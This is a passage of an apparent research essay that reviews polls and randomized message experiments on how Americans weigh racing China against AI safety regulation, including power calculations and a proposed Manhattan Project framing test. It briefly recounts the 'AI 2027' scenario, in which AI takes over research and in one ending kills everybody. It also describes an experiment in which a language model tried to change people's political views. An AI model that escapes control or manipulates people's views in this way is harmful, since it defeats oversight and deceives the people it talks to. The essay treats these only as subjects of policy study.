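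A survey respondent could give racing 10 out of 10 and also choose stricter rules, so advocates of racing and of regulation could each quote one of her answers. Real respondents also give both kinds of answer. In a Quinnipiac University poll of Americans in autumn 2026, 81% said safety should come before staying ahead in the innovation race and 69% said it was important to keep competing with China, according to Sada El-Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Egyptian news report. If Quinnipiac asked everybody both questions, at least half the respondents must have given both answers, because the two figures add up to 150%.

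In a March 2025 Change Research poll, a majority of voters wanted to keep America's lead and slow China down, and a majority also wanted stricter rules at home even if these made American companies less competitive. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a September survey of 2,051 adults, in which most people wanted AI development to slow down but also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. Both wishes are easiest to satisfy if China slows down too.

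### Domestic rules, treaties and crash programmes

Getting China to slow down would probably take an international agreement, and Americans are much less united about that than about rules for their own companies. In the May 2026 Fox News poll, 51% wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI regulation and 49% wanted it to act independently. Six in ten Democrats favoured coordination, and six in ten Republicans favoured acting alone.

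The AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that favours a cautious approach to AI, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026 (*AI Toplines*, 2026). A bill requiring safety tests before companies release their most powerful systems was supported by 71% of voters, including 72% of both Democrats and Republicans. Shared international safety standards were supported by 55% of voters, including 49% of Republicans, and opposed by 26% of voters. The question about international standards included the objection that "adversaries like China" would carry on without restrictions, while the question about testing mentioned only slower innovation and too much government control. This difference in objections may explain some of the 16-point gap in support.

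Measures aimed at foreign rivals were also popular. Export controls on AI software and hardware had 64% support (72% among Republicans and 61% among Democrats), and requiring AI companies to protect their systems from foreign governments had 70%. Securing the labs, which Harris and Harris consider the first step, therefore looks easier to sell to voters than a treaty.

None of these results measures support for a government crash programme to build superintelligence, which is the proposal most like the Manhattan Project. The closest evidence comes from Dupont and colleagues' 2024 poll, in which only 23% thought that trying to create a superintelligence was a good idea. More people called increasing government funding for AI research a bad idea than a good one, which was true of only two other policies, including a ban on new AI research. Those answers are more than two years old, and people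 might respond differently to a programme that a president had presented as a matter of national survival. Still, they give no reason to assume that people who want America to lead also want the government to pay for it.

### The AI Policy Institute's test of wording

In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute asked about government oversight of AI in eight ways, and support ranged from 59% to 78%. The institute presents this as evidence that support persists when the framing changes. Support was lowest for testing focused on national security risks, which might suggest that security language puts people off.

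But the eight questions described different policies. The 78% came from a choice between mandatory safeguards and no regulation, with users solely responsible for illegal activity. The institute writes that its central questions included the counterargument to regulation, but this one mentioned neither China nor slower innovation. The 59% question described tests that government experts were already running with AI companies, and included a warning that the tests could slow American AI development. Its security language is unlikely to explain the low figure by itself, because the question about mandatory testing also mentioned adversaries exploiting American technology and got 71% support. According to the methodology, the survey used split samples, in which different people see different versions. But the published results don't mark these questions as split, so the same people may have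 answered them one after another.

One survey question came close to testing the race argument against a security argument for safety. Voters were told that some leaders wanted to help American companies stay ahead of foreign competitors, while some officials feared national security risks from models released without review. They preferred a focus on safety review to one on "AI opportunity" by 69% to 19%, with Republicans favoring it by 62% to 23% and Democrats by 74% to 18%. This suggests that a security argument can support regulation as well as oppose it. However, the safety review option mentioned bioweapons and nuclear attacks, while the other mentioned only developing AI quickly and didn't describe what would happen if China did so first.

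In another question, 71% put keeping AI from America's enemies and maintaining the country's "strategic advantage" ahead of giving developers freedom to innovate. A supporter of the race could quote that figure, and a supporter of regulation could quote the 69% from the same survey. The answer about strategic advantage also combines two goals, so both someone who only wanted export controls and someone who wanted a Manhattan Project would have chosen it.

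The clearest effect came from changing the alternative offered to voters. The institute described a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's, which would last until research showed they would be safe. Among American voters, 63% chose the ban over no regulation, but only 21% chose it over mandatory safeguards. The ban was essentially the same both times, so a campaigner could honestly report that either a large majority or a small minority preferred it. The effect was smaller for local data centres, where support for a ban fell from 57% to 38% once voters could choose data centres with AI safeguards.

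### People who see AI as risky and support military AI

Campaigners who use the loss-of-control frame generally hope that people who see AI as dangerous will want to restrain it. The nine-country survey in *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) complicates that hope for military uses. The polling company Ipsos interviewed 9,000 people online in January 2026, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States.

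Jungherr and colleagues asked people to rate how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, on a scale from 1 to 7. The uses ranged from finding supply routes in satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. People also said how far they expected AI to cause unemployment, loss of control over their lives, political manipulation and threats to humanity's existence. The researchers predicted in advance that people who saw more risk would support military AI less, and they averaged the answers.

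Survey respondents who saw AI as riskier tended to support military AI slightly more, not less. Each extra point of perceived risk was associated with about 0.1 points more support, after controlling for other attitudes, age, sex and education. The association was more than four times as large for seeing AI as beneficial, at 0.45 points of extra support for each point, and was 0.17 for a generally hawkish outlook. The autonomous weapon was the least popular use in every country, but people who saw AI as risky tended to be more supportive of that too.

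Jungherr and colleagues suggest two explanations. People may fear AI because it is powerful, expect other countries to build military versions, and conclude that their own country needs them too. This reasoning is the logic of the race frame and resembles Futerman's valley, in which a little alarm makes racing more attractive. High risk ratings may instead show only that someone considers AI important, since the same person can think it both promising and dangerous. The survey took place at a single point in time and cannot distinguish between these explanations.

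There is some evidence that fear of rivals increases support for military AI. According to Gallup, Americans' support for developing AI-enabled weapons depends on other nations developing them first. But if fear were the main cause, people who distrusted China should have been more supportive of military AI, and Jungherr and colleagues found no clear link between the two in any of the nine countries, including Taiwan and the United States. People with more confidence in the international order were also more supportive, which is hard to explain if fear is the main motive. Some respondents may also give high ratings to whatever a survey asks about.

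The result doesn't show that warning people about AI makes them want military AI. It is also weak evidence about the loss-of-control frame in particular, because the measure of risk combined unemployment with human extinction. But it gives campaigners good reason not to assume that more fear of AI will produce more support for restraint.

### Who pays for the polls

Several of these pollsters have a stake in the results. The AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026) describes the institute's work as educating people about the "urgent need for public oversight" of AI, and says its sister organization campaigns for legislation. The institute's questions sometimes favour that view. In a June 2024 poll that TIME reported, 75% of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a "careful controlled approach" to being the first country to get extremely powerful AI. But the question defined the careful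 approach as preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States. Few people would oppose that, and the wording made safety the patriotic choice.

A survey by America's New Majority Project, which divides voters into a "New Majority" and a "Left Minority", focused on the threat from China. In it, 43% said the Chinese Communist Party becoming the world leader in AI was a greater danger than rapid AI development in the United States. The survey also found that 74% did not trust the party to keep an agreement limiting AI, which is a serious obstacle for anyone proposing a treaty.

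A poll's sponsor probably affects how large the majority for caution is more than whether there is one. SCSP, which paid for Gallup's survey, wants the United States to win the competition for AGI, so it had no obvious interest in finding that people favored keeping the rules by 80% to 9%. Fox News hired a Democratic and a Republican firm to run its polls together. The firms drew voters at random from a national file rather than from an online panel that anybody can join, and they also found that eight in ten favored caution.

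### How firm the opinions are

Many people have not thought much about these questions. A third of Pew's respondents didn't know whether China or the United States was ahead in AI. Nearly everybody picked a side in the two Fox News trade-off questions, while almost a quarter of Napolitan's respondents said they weren't sure. Some of that difference is probably due to how easy each pollster made it to avoid answering. People with no settled view may still choose the careful option because it usually sounds more sensible.

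Few pollsters have repeated these trade-off questions word for word over several years, so it is hard to tell whether opinion has been stable. Gallup surveyed another 3,152 adults for SCSP in June 2026, and its *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) reports that trust in AI was still low and that optimism about its effects on the economy and jobs had fallen. A large swing towards speed therefore seems unlikely, but the 80% figure dates from 2025.

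America's New Majority Project came closest to measuring how framing AI as a race affects public opinion. By mid-2024, it had asked people whether they preferred to limit rapid AI development or allow it, and 66% chose limits while 19% chose rapid development. It then asked them to consider the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI and repeated the question. Support for limits fell to 50%, and support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose to 33%. If the China argument caused this shift, it changed many people's minds, but most still did not support racing.

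The poll can't show how much of the 14-point rise, if any, came from the argument about China. The same people answered twice within a few minutes, and some may have guessed what the pollster wanted to hear or changed an answer they had never felt strongly about. Randomized message tests include a comparison group that doesn't hear the argument, but everyone in this poll who answered twice heard about China in between.

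## What controlled experiments on messages have found

In the best-known experiment on security arguments about AI, telling Americans that their country had to stay ahead of China did not measurably raise their support for military AI. Warning them that an arms race could end in war slightly lowered that support. Most later experiments have tested other themes, such as jobs, children and health care. No published experiment appears to have tested the Manhattan Project comparison on its own, so nobody can yet say whether it wins more support than a plain description of the same policy.

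### Why experimenters assign messages at random

Like the America's New Majority Project poll on China, a survey at Harvard University in March 2026 had no comparison group. It asked people the same questions before and after a talk and discussion about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and 89 people answered both times. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that their median estimate of the risk that unimpeded AI development would cause human extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. People with little prior familiarity with the subject moved most, with 60% raising their estimate and none lowering it. None of the self-described experts raised their estimate, and 20% lowered it.

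The event may well have caused the change, but the organizers could have tested this by admitting a random half of the applicants and sending every applicant the same questions. Message experiments use this design, with a paragraph of text instead of a talk.

### The US-China arms race experiment

Zhang and Dafoe ran their experiment in 2018, within a larger survey of American attitudes to AI. They published the results in January 2019, almost four years before ChatGPT came out, in the Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. The polling firm YouGov supplied a sample of 2,000 adults, matched to the US population, and Zhang and Dafoe registered their analysis in advance so that they couldn't pick a favourable one later.

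Everybody read a short news item. It said leading analysts believed that an "AI arms race" was beginning, with the United States and China spending billions of dollars on AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons, cyber operations, propaganda and military command. A control group of 510 people read nothing else. The others also read one of three messages:

- Nationalism (505 people): Some military and technology leaders want the government to spend much more on AI to stay ahead of China, and to work with American companies on advanced systems, particularly for military use. A leaked memo by a senior National Security Council official says that China has the basic components for winning the race. It recalls America's success in the competition for nuclear weapons and warns of "China's 21st Century Manhattan Project".
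- War risks (493 people): Some prominent thinkers fear that the two countries will rush to deploy military AI that they do not fully understand or cannot control. This could cause catastrophic accidents, such as a rapid automated escalation involving cyber and nuclear weapons. Elon Musk calls competition for AI superiority between nations the "most likely cause of World War Three".
- Common humanity (492 people): The same warning about catastrophic accidents, but with the physicist Stephen Hawking in place of Musk. Hawking says that AI could be "the worst event in the history of our civilization", but also that researchers who manage it properly can create AI for the good of the world.

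People then said how much they agreed with two policies. The first was to invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The second was to work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages. The percentages below come from the full answer tables that the Center for the Governance of AI published.

| Message | Agreed with military investment | Disagreed with military investment | Agreed with cooperation |
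|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 49% | 14% | 49% |
| Nationalism | 48% | 17% | 46% |
| War risks | 46% | 20% | 50% |
| Common humanity | 50% | 13% | 51% |

Zhang and Dafoe report that the war-risk message reduced agreement with military investment by 27%. This figure is the drop in the average score relative to the control group's, not the share of people who changed their minds or a percentage-point fall in support. They scored answers from −2 for "strongly disagree" to 2 for "strongly agree", and assigned the average score to anyone who said they didn't know. The control group averaged about 0.613 and the war-risk group about 0.446, a difference of 27% of the control group's score but only about 4% of the scale's full range. If they had numbered the same answers from 1 to 5, the same change would have been a fall of less than 5%.

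The share of respondents who agreed fell by three percentage points, and the share who disagreed rose by six. More than twice as many people still supported the investment as opposed it. The executive summary from the Center for the Governance of AI better conveys the size of the effect, stating only that the message "slightly decreases" support.

The result for the common humanity message makes even this effect less certain. That group read an identical warning about accidents, with only a different closing quotation, and its results were almost the same as the control group's. The mention of a third world war may have caused the effect, or Hawking's hopeful ending may have cancelled out the warning. The choice of speaker seems a weaker explanation, because in an online experiment about AI's effects on the environment, having a scientist rather than a journalist deliver the message made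 very little difference.

Chance could also explain the result. Zhang and Dafoe tested three messages on two policies, which makes six comparisons with the control group. If no message had any effect and the comparisons were independent, there would still be about a one in four chance that at least one would look statistically significant.

The nationalism message did no better than the control. But the control group had also read that the United States and China were in an arms race, which may already have raised its support. The Center for the Governance of AI cites a 2018 Brookings survey in which support for AI in warfare rose if adversaries were developing it. The experiment therefore tests whether making the race argument more forcefully increases support among people who have just read about the race, not how they would have answered if nobody had mentioned China.

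The message also used the Manhattan Project comparison, but in a way few advocates do. It presented a Chinese project as a reason for alarm rather than a model to copy. People read the comparison alongside a leaked memo, a call for spending and a proposal for military partnerships. If the comparison attracted some readers while the military partnerships put others off, the two effects could have cancelled out.

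Respondents did not treat racing and cooperating as opposites. The Center for the Governance of AI found almost no correlation between support for the two policies (−0.05, where −1 would mean that everyone who liked one disliked the other). The correlation was −0.12 in the group that read about the risk of war, and Zhang and Dafoe think this message made people slightly more likely to see a conflict between the policies. They suggest that campaigners who want cooperation should explain how military investment makes it less likely, which none of the messages in the experiment did.

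### How small an effect an experiment can find

An experiment can fail to find an effect because there is none or because it has too few participants. The larger the sample, the smaller the effect it can reliably detect. Researchers usually express the size of an effect in standard deviations, which measure how widely individual answers vary.

Suppose two groups have *n* people each. By chance alone, the gap between their averages typically varies by √(2/*n*) standard deviations, an amount called the standard error. Researchers normally call a gap significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors. If they also want "80% power", meaning a four in five chance of finding an effect that is really there, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. The total is 2.8, so the smallest effect they can reliably detect is:

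2.8 × √(2/*n*) standard deviations

When about half of people answer yes to a yes-or-no question, one standard deviation is 50 percentage points.

| People in each group | Smallest reliably detectable effect | On an evenly split yes-or-no question |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.89 standard deviations | 44 points |
| 500 | 0.18 | 9 points |
| 1,570 | 0.10 | 5 points |
| 6,270 | 0.05 | 2.5 points |

Zhang and Dafoe had about 500 people in each group, so they could reliably detect only effects of about 0.18 standard deviations or more. A five-point increase in support would be very useful to a campaign, but an experiment of this size would miss it about two times in three. The finding that the nationalism and common humanity messages "failed" to change preferences therefore rules out large effects but not small ones. For the nationalism message, a true increase in support for military investment of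 more than about a tenth of a standard deviation is also unlikely, because support was slightly lower in that group than in the control group.

The war-risk effect was about 0.15 standard deviations, which is smaller than the experiment could reliably detect, so the estimate may be too high. With groups of 500, a difference has to exceed about 0.12 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If the true effect were 0.1, the estimate could have been significant only by being too high.

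Learning whom a message persuades is even harder. The sample included 470 Republicans, or roughly 118 in each group. Among them, the experiment could reliably detect only effects of at least 0.36 standard deviations, or 18 percentage points on an evenly split question. It could therefore have missed a substantial effect of the race message on Republicans.

Lawmakers are a still smaller population. A test with 20 congressional staff in each group would detect only a very large effect. Even if all 535 members of Congress took part, researchers could reliably detect only differences of about 0.24 standard deviations or more. Researchers who ran experiments on state legislators had many more people to draw on.

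### Which messages people say would make them act

In October 2025 the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilize the public over AI risks, worked with the agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations to test 18 messages on 1,063 Americans. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. Three messages covered each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk (the danger that AI could wipe out humanity).

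Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the person picked the ones most and least likely to make them take an action such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each person saw each message about three times on average, alongside different messages. This method, called maximum difference scaling, keeps people from rating every message highly.

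Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by messages about children, which were also the most consistent. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Messages about existential risk came last and ranked worst or second-worst among most groups of the public. People aged 18 to 24 were somewhat more receptive to them, ranking them fourth of six.

The weapons of mass destruction theme, the closest to a national security message, appealed most to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. This fits the surveys in which older people and Republicans cared more about leading in AI. But none of the six themes was about China or a race, so the test does not show how the race frame would have done against jobs or children. Existential risk, the theme closest to the loss-of-control frame, did poorly, which should concern campaigners who rely on extinction to get the public's attention.

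The test by Trippenbach and colleagues has no control group and does not measure anyone's opinion before or after, though they describe it as experimental validation. It only ranks 18 messages against one another, so the lowest-ranked message could still win support, and the top one might change nobody's mind. People may also choose the message they find most moving without acting on it. This is a serious problem for jobs, the theme that scored highest. In their own focus groups, the researchers found that people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

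The researchers argue that extinction messages are weak because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to connect with dangers outside their own experience. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI. A simpler explanation is that many people find extinction unlikely, in which case giving them evidence might help more than changing the subject.

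The test also does not show which policies the messages would help. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that public concern about jobs and children will lead to safety tests before release, independent audits, liability rules and protection for whistleblowers, all of which could also reduce catastrophic risks. They admit that governments might only set age limits for chatbots.

### Single sentences and whole articles

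Some experiments measure changes in opinion against a control group but don't mention China. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) gave people one-sentence messages, some with pictures. The positive sentence suggested that AI could make people safer and solve many of the world's problems. The negative one mentioned dangers and disruption, and said AI "could spell the end of humanity". Support for developing AI was 58% among people who read neither sentence, 59% among those who read the positive one and 55% among those who read the negative one, so the negative sentence made at most a small difference.

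A later experiment used much longer messages. In May 2024, researchers surveyed 3,165 Americans, all of whom read a brief definition of AI. One group then read a 426-word mock news article on AI's benefits, another read a 405-word one on its risks, and a control group read neither. Both articles covered health care, jobs, public safety and education. The researchers asked respondents how AI would affect these areas, whether its benefits outweighed its risks, whether they supported developing it, and how important federal regulation was.

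They concluded that the articles strongly influenced beliefs about AI and support for its development. With about 1,050 people in each group, they could detect effects of roughly 0.12 standard deviations, considerably smaller than those Zhang and Dafoe could detect. Neither article made a national security argument. The positive one mentioned facial recognition as a way to improve public safety, but this concerns crime at home rather than threats from a rival state.

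The two experiments suggest that a full article changes more minds than a sentence. But the articles covered different subjects from Bingaman's sentences, and the public had heard much more about AI by 2024, so length is only one possible explanation. Zhang and Dafoe's messages were two short paragraphs long, closer in length to Bingaman's. A security argument might be more persuasive than their results suggest if it were presented in longer, more vivid material, such as the invented crises that other experimenters have used.

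Messages can also change support for regulation. In the experiment on AI and the environment, positive messages reduced support for regulating AI and increased support for subsidizing its adoption, while negative messages did the opposite. This is some reason to expect that a well-designed security message could change policy support too, though people's views may be easier to change on environmental damage than on China.

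### Changing the policy instead of the message

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, randomized the contents of policies rather than the arguments for them. They surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Each person compared nine pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI, with three pairs each on the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed to strengthen safety or innovation, whether governments or technology companies would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international.

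People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety instead of innovation. Their preferences for governments over companies and for international over national rules were about a quarter as strong. Left-right ideology made no clear difference. People with high incomes, a good education and managerial or professional jobs favoured safety less strongly, so the public's views may not be a reliable guide to those of officials.

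Respondents also favored safety over innovation in the questions on warfare, even though they had all just read that AI could bring battlefield advantages as well as risks. This is encouraging for supporters of restraint, because simply thinking about war did not make people put innovation first. Respondents preferred international rules more strongly for warfare than for policing or the workplace. But people in the two countries whose agreement would matter most were less supportive of international rules. Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules, and Chinese respondents preferred national ones.

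Lundgren and Tallberg did not test a security message. All participants read the same balanced introduction, and none were told that a rival would gain from stricter rules. The experiment therefore shows which kinds of rules people prefer, but not whether a security argument would increase their support for them. The 12-point gap is much larger than the three-point fall in agreement that followed Zhang and Dafoe's war-risk message. The two experiments measured different things, but the difference in size is a reason to suspect that what campaigners ask for matters more than how they argue for it.

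### How long effects last and what a reply does

None of these experiments on AI messages surveyed people again days or weeks later. Zhang and Dafoe, for instance, asked for opinions straight after the message. A law can take months or years to pass, so an effect that lasts an afternoon does little to help pass one. Effects can last longer, though. Zhang and Dafoe suggest testing newspaper opinion pieces, and cite work by Coppock and colleagues (2018) on their long-lasting effects on public opinion. Nobody seems to have tested whether arguments about AI and China also have lasting effects.

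Measuring how an effect fades takes many more people than detecting it at first, because an effect half as large takes four times as many people to detect. Suppose a message has an effect of 0.1 standard deviations on the first day and 0.05 two weeks later. Researchers need about 1,570 people in each group to detect the first effect and 6,270 to detect the second. If three in ten people did not answer the second survey, researchers would have to start with almost 9,000 in each group.

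Opponents will also respond to a campaign's messages. Amsalem and Zoizner found that frames had only small effects when people met competing ones. Most of these experiments presented only one side, which suggests that they overstate what a campaign would achieve. Opponents of the race frame can reply that companies use fear of China to avoid rules. Trippenbach and colleagues warn that powerful interests could answer safety messages by dismissing concern about AI as a moral panic or regulatory overreach.

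An opponent of a message can also warn people before they hear it. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) describes experiments in which some people, chosen at random, saw a short general warning. They then had a conversation of at least three exchanges with a language model that tried to change their views. In the second study, another group was also told the model's goal. The warning gave people some protection against persuasion. It concerned persuasion by AI, so it may not work as well against a senator or an advertisement. Still, a group that expected its opponents to invoke China or extinction could easily and cheaply issue a brief warning beforehand.

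### A test of the Manhattan Project comparison

To measure the effect of the Manhattan Project comparison, researchers would have to vary it while keeping the rest of the message the same. They have run a similar experiment about China, in which policymakers and scientists read about a hypothetical proposal for research with scientists in either China or Germany. The country was chosen at random, and the proposals were otherwise identical. Participants were less willing to support the collaboration when it was with scientists in China.

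An experiment on the Manhattan Project comparison would have to vary the policy as well as the comparison, because advocates use it to call for very different policies. The following invented messages vary both.

| Policy | Plain version | Manhattan Project version | Apollo version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build it first | "The government should fund a national programme to build superintelligence." | "The government should fund a Manhattan Project to build superintelligence." | "The government should fund an Apollo programme to build superintelligence." |
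| Make it safe | "The government should fund a national programme to make advanced AI safe." | "The government should fund a Manhattan Project to make advanced AI safe." | "The government should fund an Apollo programme to make advanced AI safe." |
| Hold back | "The government should negotiate a worldwide ban on building superintelligence." | "The government should negotiate a worldwide ban on building superintelligence, so that we do not repeat the Manhattan Project." | None |

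Each of eight groups would read one message and say how strongly they supported its policy. All the messages about programmes would give the same cost, deadline and responsible agency, because otherwise people might take "Manhattan Project" as information about how much the government would spend. None would mention China. The Apollo versions would help separate the effect of the bomb from the effect of any famous government success.

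With 1,570 people in each group, the experiment would need 12,560 people, fewer than Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed. Researchers could then detect whether the comparison changed support for each policy by 0.1 standard deviations. Testing whether the comparison helps one policy more than another takes more people, because the uncertainty in the two effects adds up. The formula becomes 2.8 × √(4/*n*), so groups of 1,570 could reliably detect only differences of at least 0.14 standard deviations. Detecting a difference of 0.1 would take about 3,140 people in each group, or about 25,000 in all.

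Careless reading would increase the required sample size further. In Lundgren and Tallberg's American sample, 44% of people failed a demanding attention check. If four in ten people skipped the message, an effect of 0.1 among those who read it would shrink to 0.06 across the whole group, and each group would need almost 4,400 people. Researchers could reduce the problem by checking attention before assigning the messages and excluding those who fail. Excluding people based on a later check would risk making the groups incomparable, because the messages themselves might affect who passed.

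After answering about the policy they were assigned, participants should also rate their support for the other two. A safety campaigner needs to know whether talk of a Manhattan Project for safety also increases support for a government race to superintelligence. If it raised support for the safety programme by four points and for the race by six, the campaign could report a successful message even though it had raised support more for the policy it opposed.

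## Fictional scenarios and mock-up campaigns

Fictional stories about AI disasters have reached large audiences and at least one vice president, but nobody has shown that they win support for a particular policy. The best evidence of such stories' effects comes from *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war. The film made Americans think and worry more about nuclear war but had almost no effect on the policies they wanted.

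Campaigners publish fiction about AI to persuade, while researchers make mock-ups, such as the mock news articles in the 2024 experiment, to test or illustrate a message. Some of this material is mistaken for real, whatever its makers intended. For example, a campaign might film an actor playing a senator who calls for a Manhattan Project for AI safety. The speech is fiction when it is part of a drama, and a mock-up when researchers show it to volunteers and then tell them it was staged. If somebody posts 20 seconds of it without the title, many viewers will believe that a senator said it.

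### Asking people to play the president

In two randomized experiments posted on LessWrong, a researcher tried to change Americans' views on international cooperation over AI. The first had 39 participants and asked whom they would trust with sole control of superintelligence, going through the possibilities until most concluded that nobody should have it. The second had 40 participants and cast them as a US president deciding whether to authorize a pre-emptive military strike after China had made an AI breakthrough.

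Neither exercise significantly changed attitudes to cooperation. But 90% of conservatives authorized the strike, compared with 20% of liberals.

Groups of about 20 people can reliably reveal only effects of about 0.9 standard deviations or more, and attitudes had little room to improve. On a scale from 1 to 7, agreement that no single country should have sole control averaged above 6, and preference for a joint international project over a race averaged between 5.6 and 6.1. If the standard deviation was about one point, the first average could hardly have risen enough to be detected. The lack of an effect is therefore very weak evidence about whether such exercises work. The high averages may not mean much either, since people would probably object to sole control of anything.

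The gap between conservatives and liberals is harder to attribute to chance. If only the people who read the scenario answered the question, and they were split evenly between the two groups, the figures would represent nine of ten conservatives and two of ten liberals. If the groups did not really differ, a gap this large would appear in fewer than one in a hundred experiments. But with only ten people in each group, its true size is very uncertain. The real share could be from about 56% to nearly 100% for conservatives, and from 3% to 56% for liberals. The gap is also not a framing effect, because the researcher could not assign people's politics at random.

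Conservatives and liberals had similar views on cooperation, so some people apparently favoured a joint project and were also willing to bomb China. Zhang and Dafoe likewise found almost no correlation between support for racing and support for cooperating. A campaigner who tested a crisis scenario only by asking viewers about cooperation could miss that it had also made many of them consider war.

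*Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* describes a similar pilot with 42 people from LessWrong's Telegram channel. In its scenario, China's AI is rapidly improving itself, and China plans to hand it control of the military within days or weeks. The president's advisers unanimously recommend a strike, and no more reliable intelligence will arrive in time. Of the participants who read this scenario, 38% (probably eight of 21) authorized the strike.

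Those readers also thought cooperation between the two countries over the next century was more likely than the control group did. They put the chance of a robust joint pause in AI development at 19%, against 13% in the control group, and of mutual inspections at 28%, against 23%. The combined result for four such questions was just statistically significant (p = 0.040). However, one person's answers to similar questions tend to rise and fall together, and a test that ignores this overstates the evidence. The pilot also measured expectations rather than preferences, so someone could think a frightening crisis would push both governments into a treaty without becoming more supportive of one.

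### "AI 2027"

The AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit, published the scenario "AI 2027" in 2025. According to the summary that Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, "AI 2027" was a "best guess" about the effects of superhuman AI and drew on trends, war games and expert feedback.

Rivalry between the United States and China drives the story in Inference Magazine's *AI 2027*. AI does all AI research by September 2027. Both governments nationalize their projects, and the labs stop releasing their best models. Other countries learn of the race only when a whistleblower talks to the *New York Times*, and by then they cannot stop it. The scenario has two endings. In one, the race continues and AI kills everybody. In the other, the White House brings the country's computing power under central control, adds outside oversight and slows down.

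AI 2027 says that its slowdown ending is not a policy recommendation, but because the only other ending is bad, the slowdown is bound to look like advice. It is closer to the secured national project that Harris and Harris want than to an international treaty.

"AI 2027" reached people well outside the AI industry. AI Futures Project's *AI 2027 media reactions criticism* lists interviews on the *New York Times* podcast Hard Fork, the legal site Lawfare and the conservative host Glenn Beck's show. Vice President Vance told the columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it. Some people who work on AI safety thought that he, like many other readers, saw it mainly as a warning about competition with China. Others were encouraged that he didn't dismiss the idea of slowing down, and pointed out that Washington had seen new technology as a contest with China for over a decade. Both interpretations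 are plausible, but neither is evidence that the scenario changed what the government did.

The group later made a much more explicit request. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the group proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making labs more transparent, and spreading power across more companies and countries. Spreading power this way is hard to reconcile with a single national project. A reader who remembers only the story could end up supporting something quite different from what the group now wants.

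### The Future of Life Institute's films

The Future of Life Institute's short film *Artificial Escalation* also draws on the rivalry between the United States and China. It is set in 2032, after both countries have built AI into the systems that control their nuclear weapons. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Artificial Escalation* (2023), both wanted better intelligence and more time for their commanders to decide. The institute's *Artificial Escalation* describes American, Chinese and Taiwanese commanders who discover in a crisis that everything has sped up and that they have little time to understand it. In the film, these AI systems endanger both countries, whereas a supporter of the race frame would say that the United States needs them before China has them. The institute's earlier film *Slaughterbots* (2017), about swarms of tiny killer drones, relies much less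 on rivalry between states.

The documented response to *Artificial Escalation* is mostly press coverage. The Bulletin ran an accompanying opinion piece, and in *Max Tegmark*, TIME interviewed the physicist, who leads the institute, about the film and AI regulation. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) recounts that President Biden and President Xi agreed in November 2024 that AI must never replace human judgment in decisions to launch nuclear weapons. The agreement addressed the danger in the film, but the timing alone is no evidence that the film influenced either government.

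### What "The Day After" changed

No published study appears to have measured how "AI 2027" or *Artificial Escalation* affected public opinion, but social scientists studied *The Day After* intensively. The film, which ABC broadcast on 20 November 1983, follows ordinary people around Lawrence, Kansas, through a nuclear attack and the radiation sickness afterwards. *Remember! it's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012) puts the audience at about 100 million. The film-makers turned down government help because the Defense Department insisted that the script blame the Soviet Union for the war. Campaigners for a nuclear freeze, which would have stopped both superpowers from adding to their arsenals, organized viewing parties. They expected the film to win them many recruits, and supporters of nuclear deterrence feared that it would.

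Adams (1984), in *Before and After "The Day After"*, reports telephone interviews with 510 people before the broadcast that evening and 418 after it. Support for a mutual freeze didn't change, and neither did views on how likely or severe a nuclear war would be. Samples of this size can reliably detect a shift of about nine percentage points, so Adams could have missed a smaller one.

The one clear change favoured President Reagan. The share of people who refused to say whether he or Walter Mondale, a Democratic presidential candidate, was more likely to preside over a nuclear war rose from 47% to 58%. *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986), the published version of the research, calls this a "rally-round-the-flag" effect. The film may not have caused all of the change, because Secretary of State George Shultz defended the administration's policy on ABC straight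 afterwards, and some people interviewed later that night may have watched him.

For *Attitudes about Arms Control and Effects of "The Day After"* (1984), Nelson and Slem gave 370 students a questionnaire eight days before the film and again ten days after it, without telling them why. Only those who watched it became significantly more anxious about nuclear war and more convinced of its harmful effects. Their attitudes to arms control didn't change significantly. Nelson and Slem explain that those attitudes also depended on beliefs the film didn't address, including what people thought of Soviet goals and how much they valued nuclear superiority. Similarly, a film about runaway AI might convince viewers that superintelligence is dangerous without changing their belief that China would cheat on a treaty.

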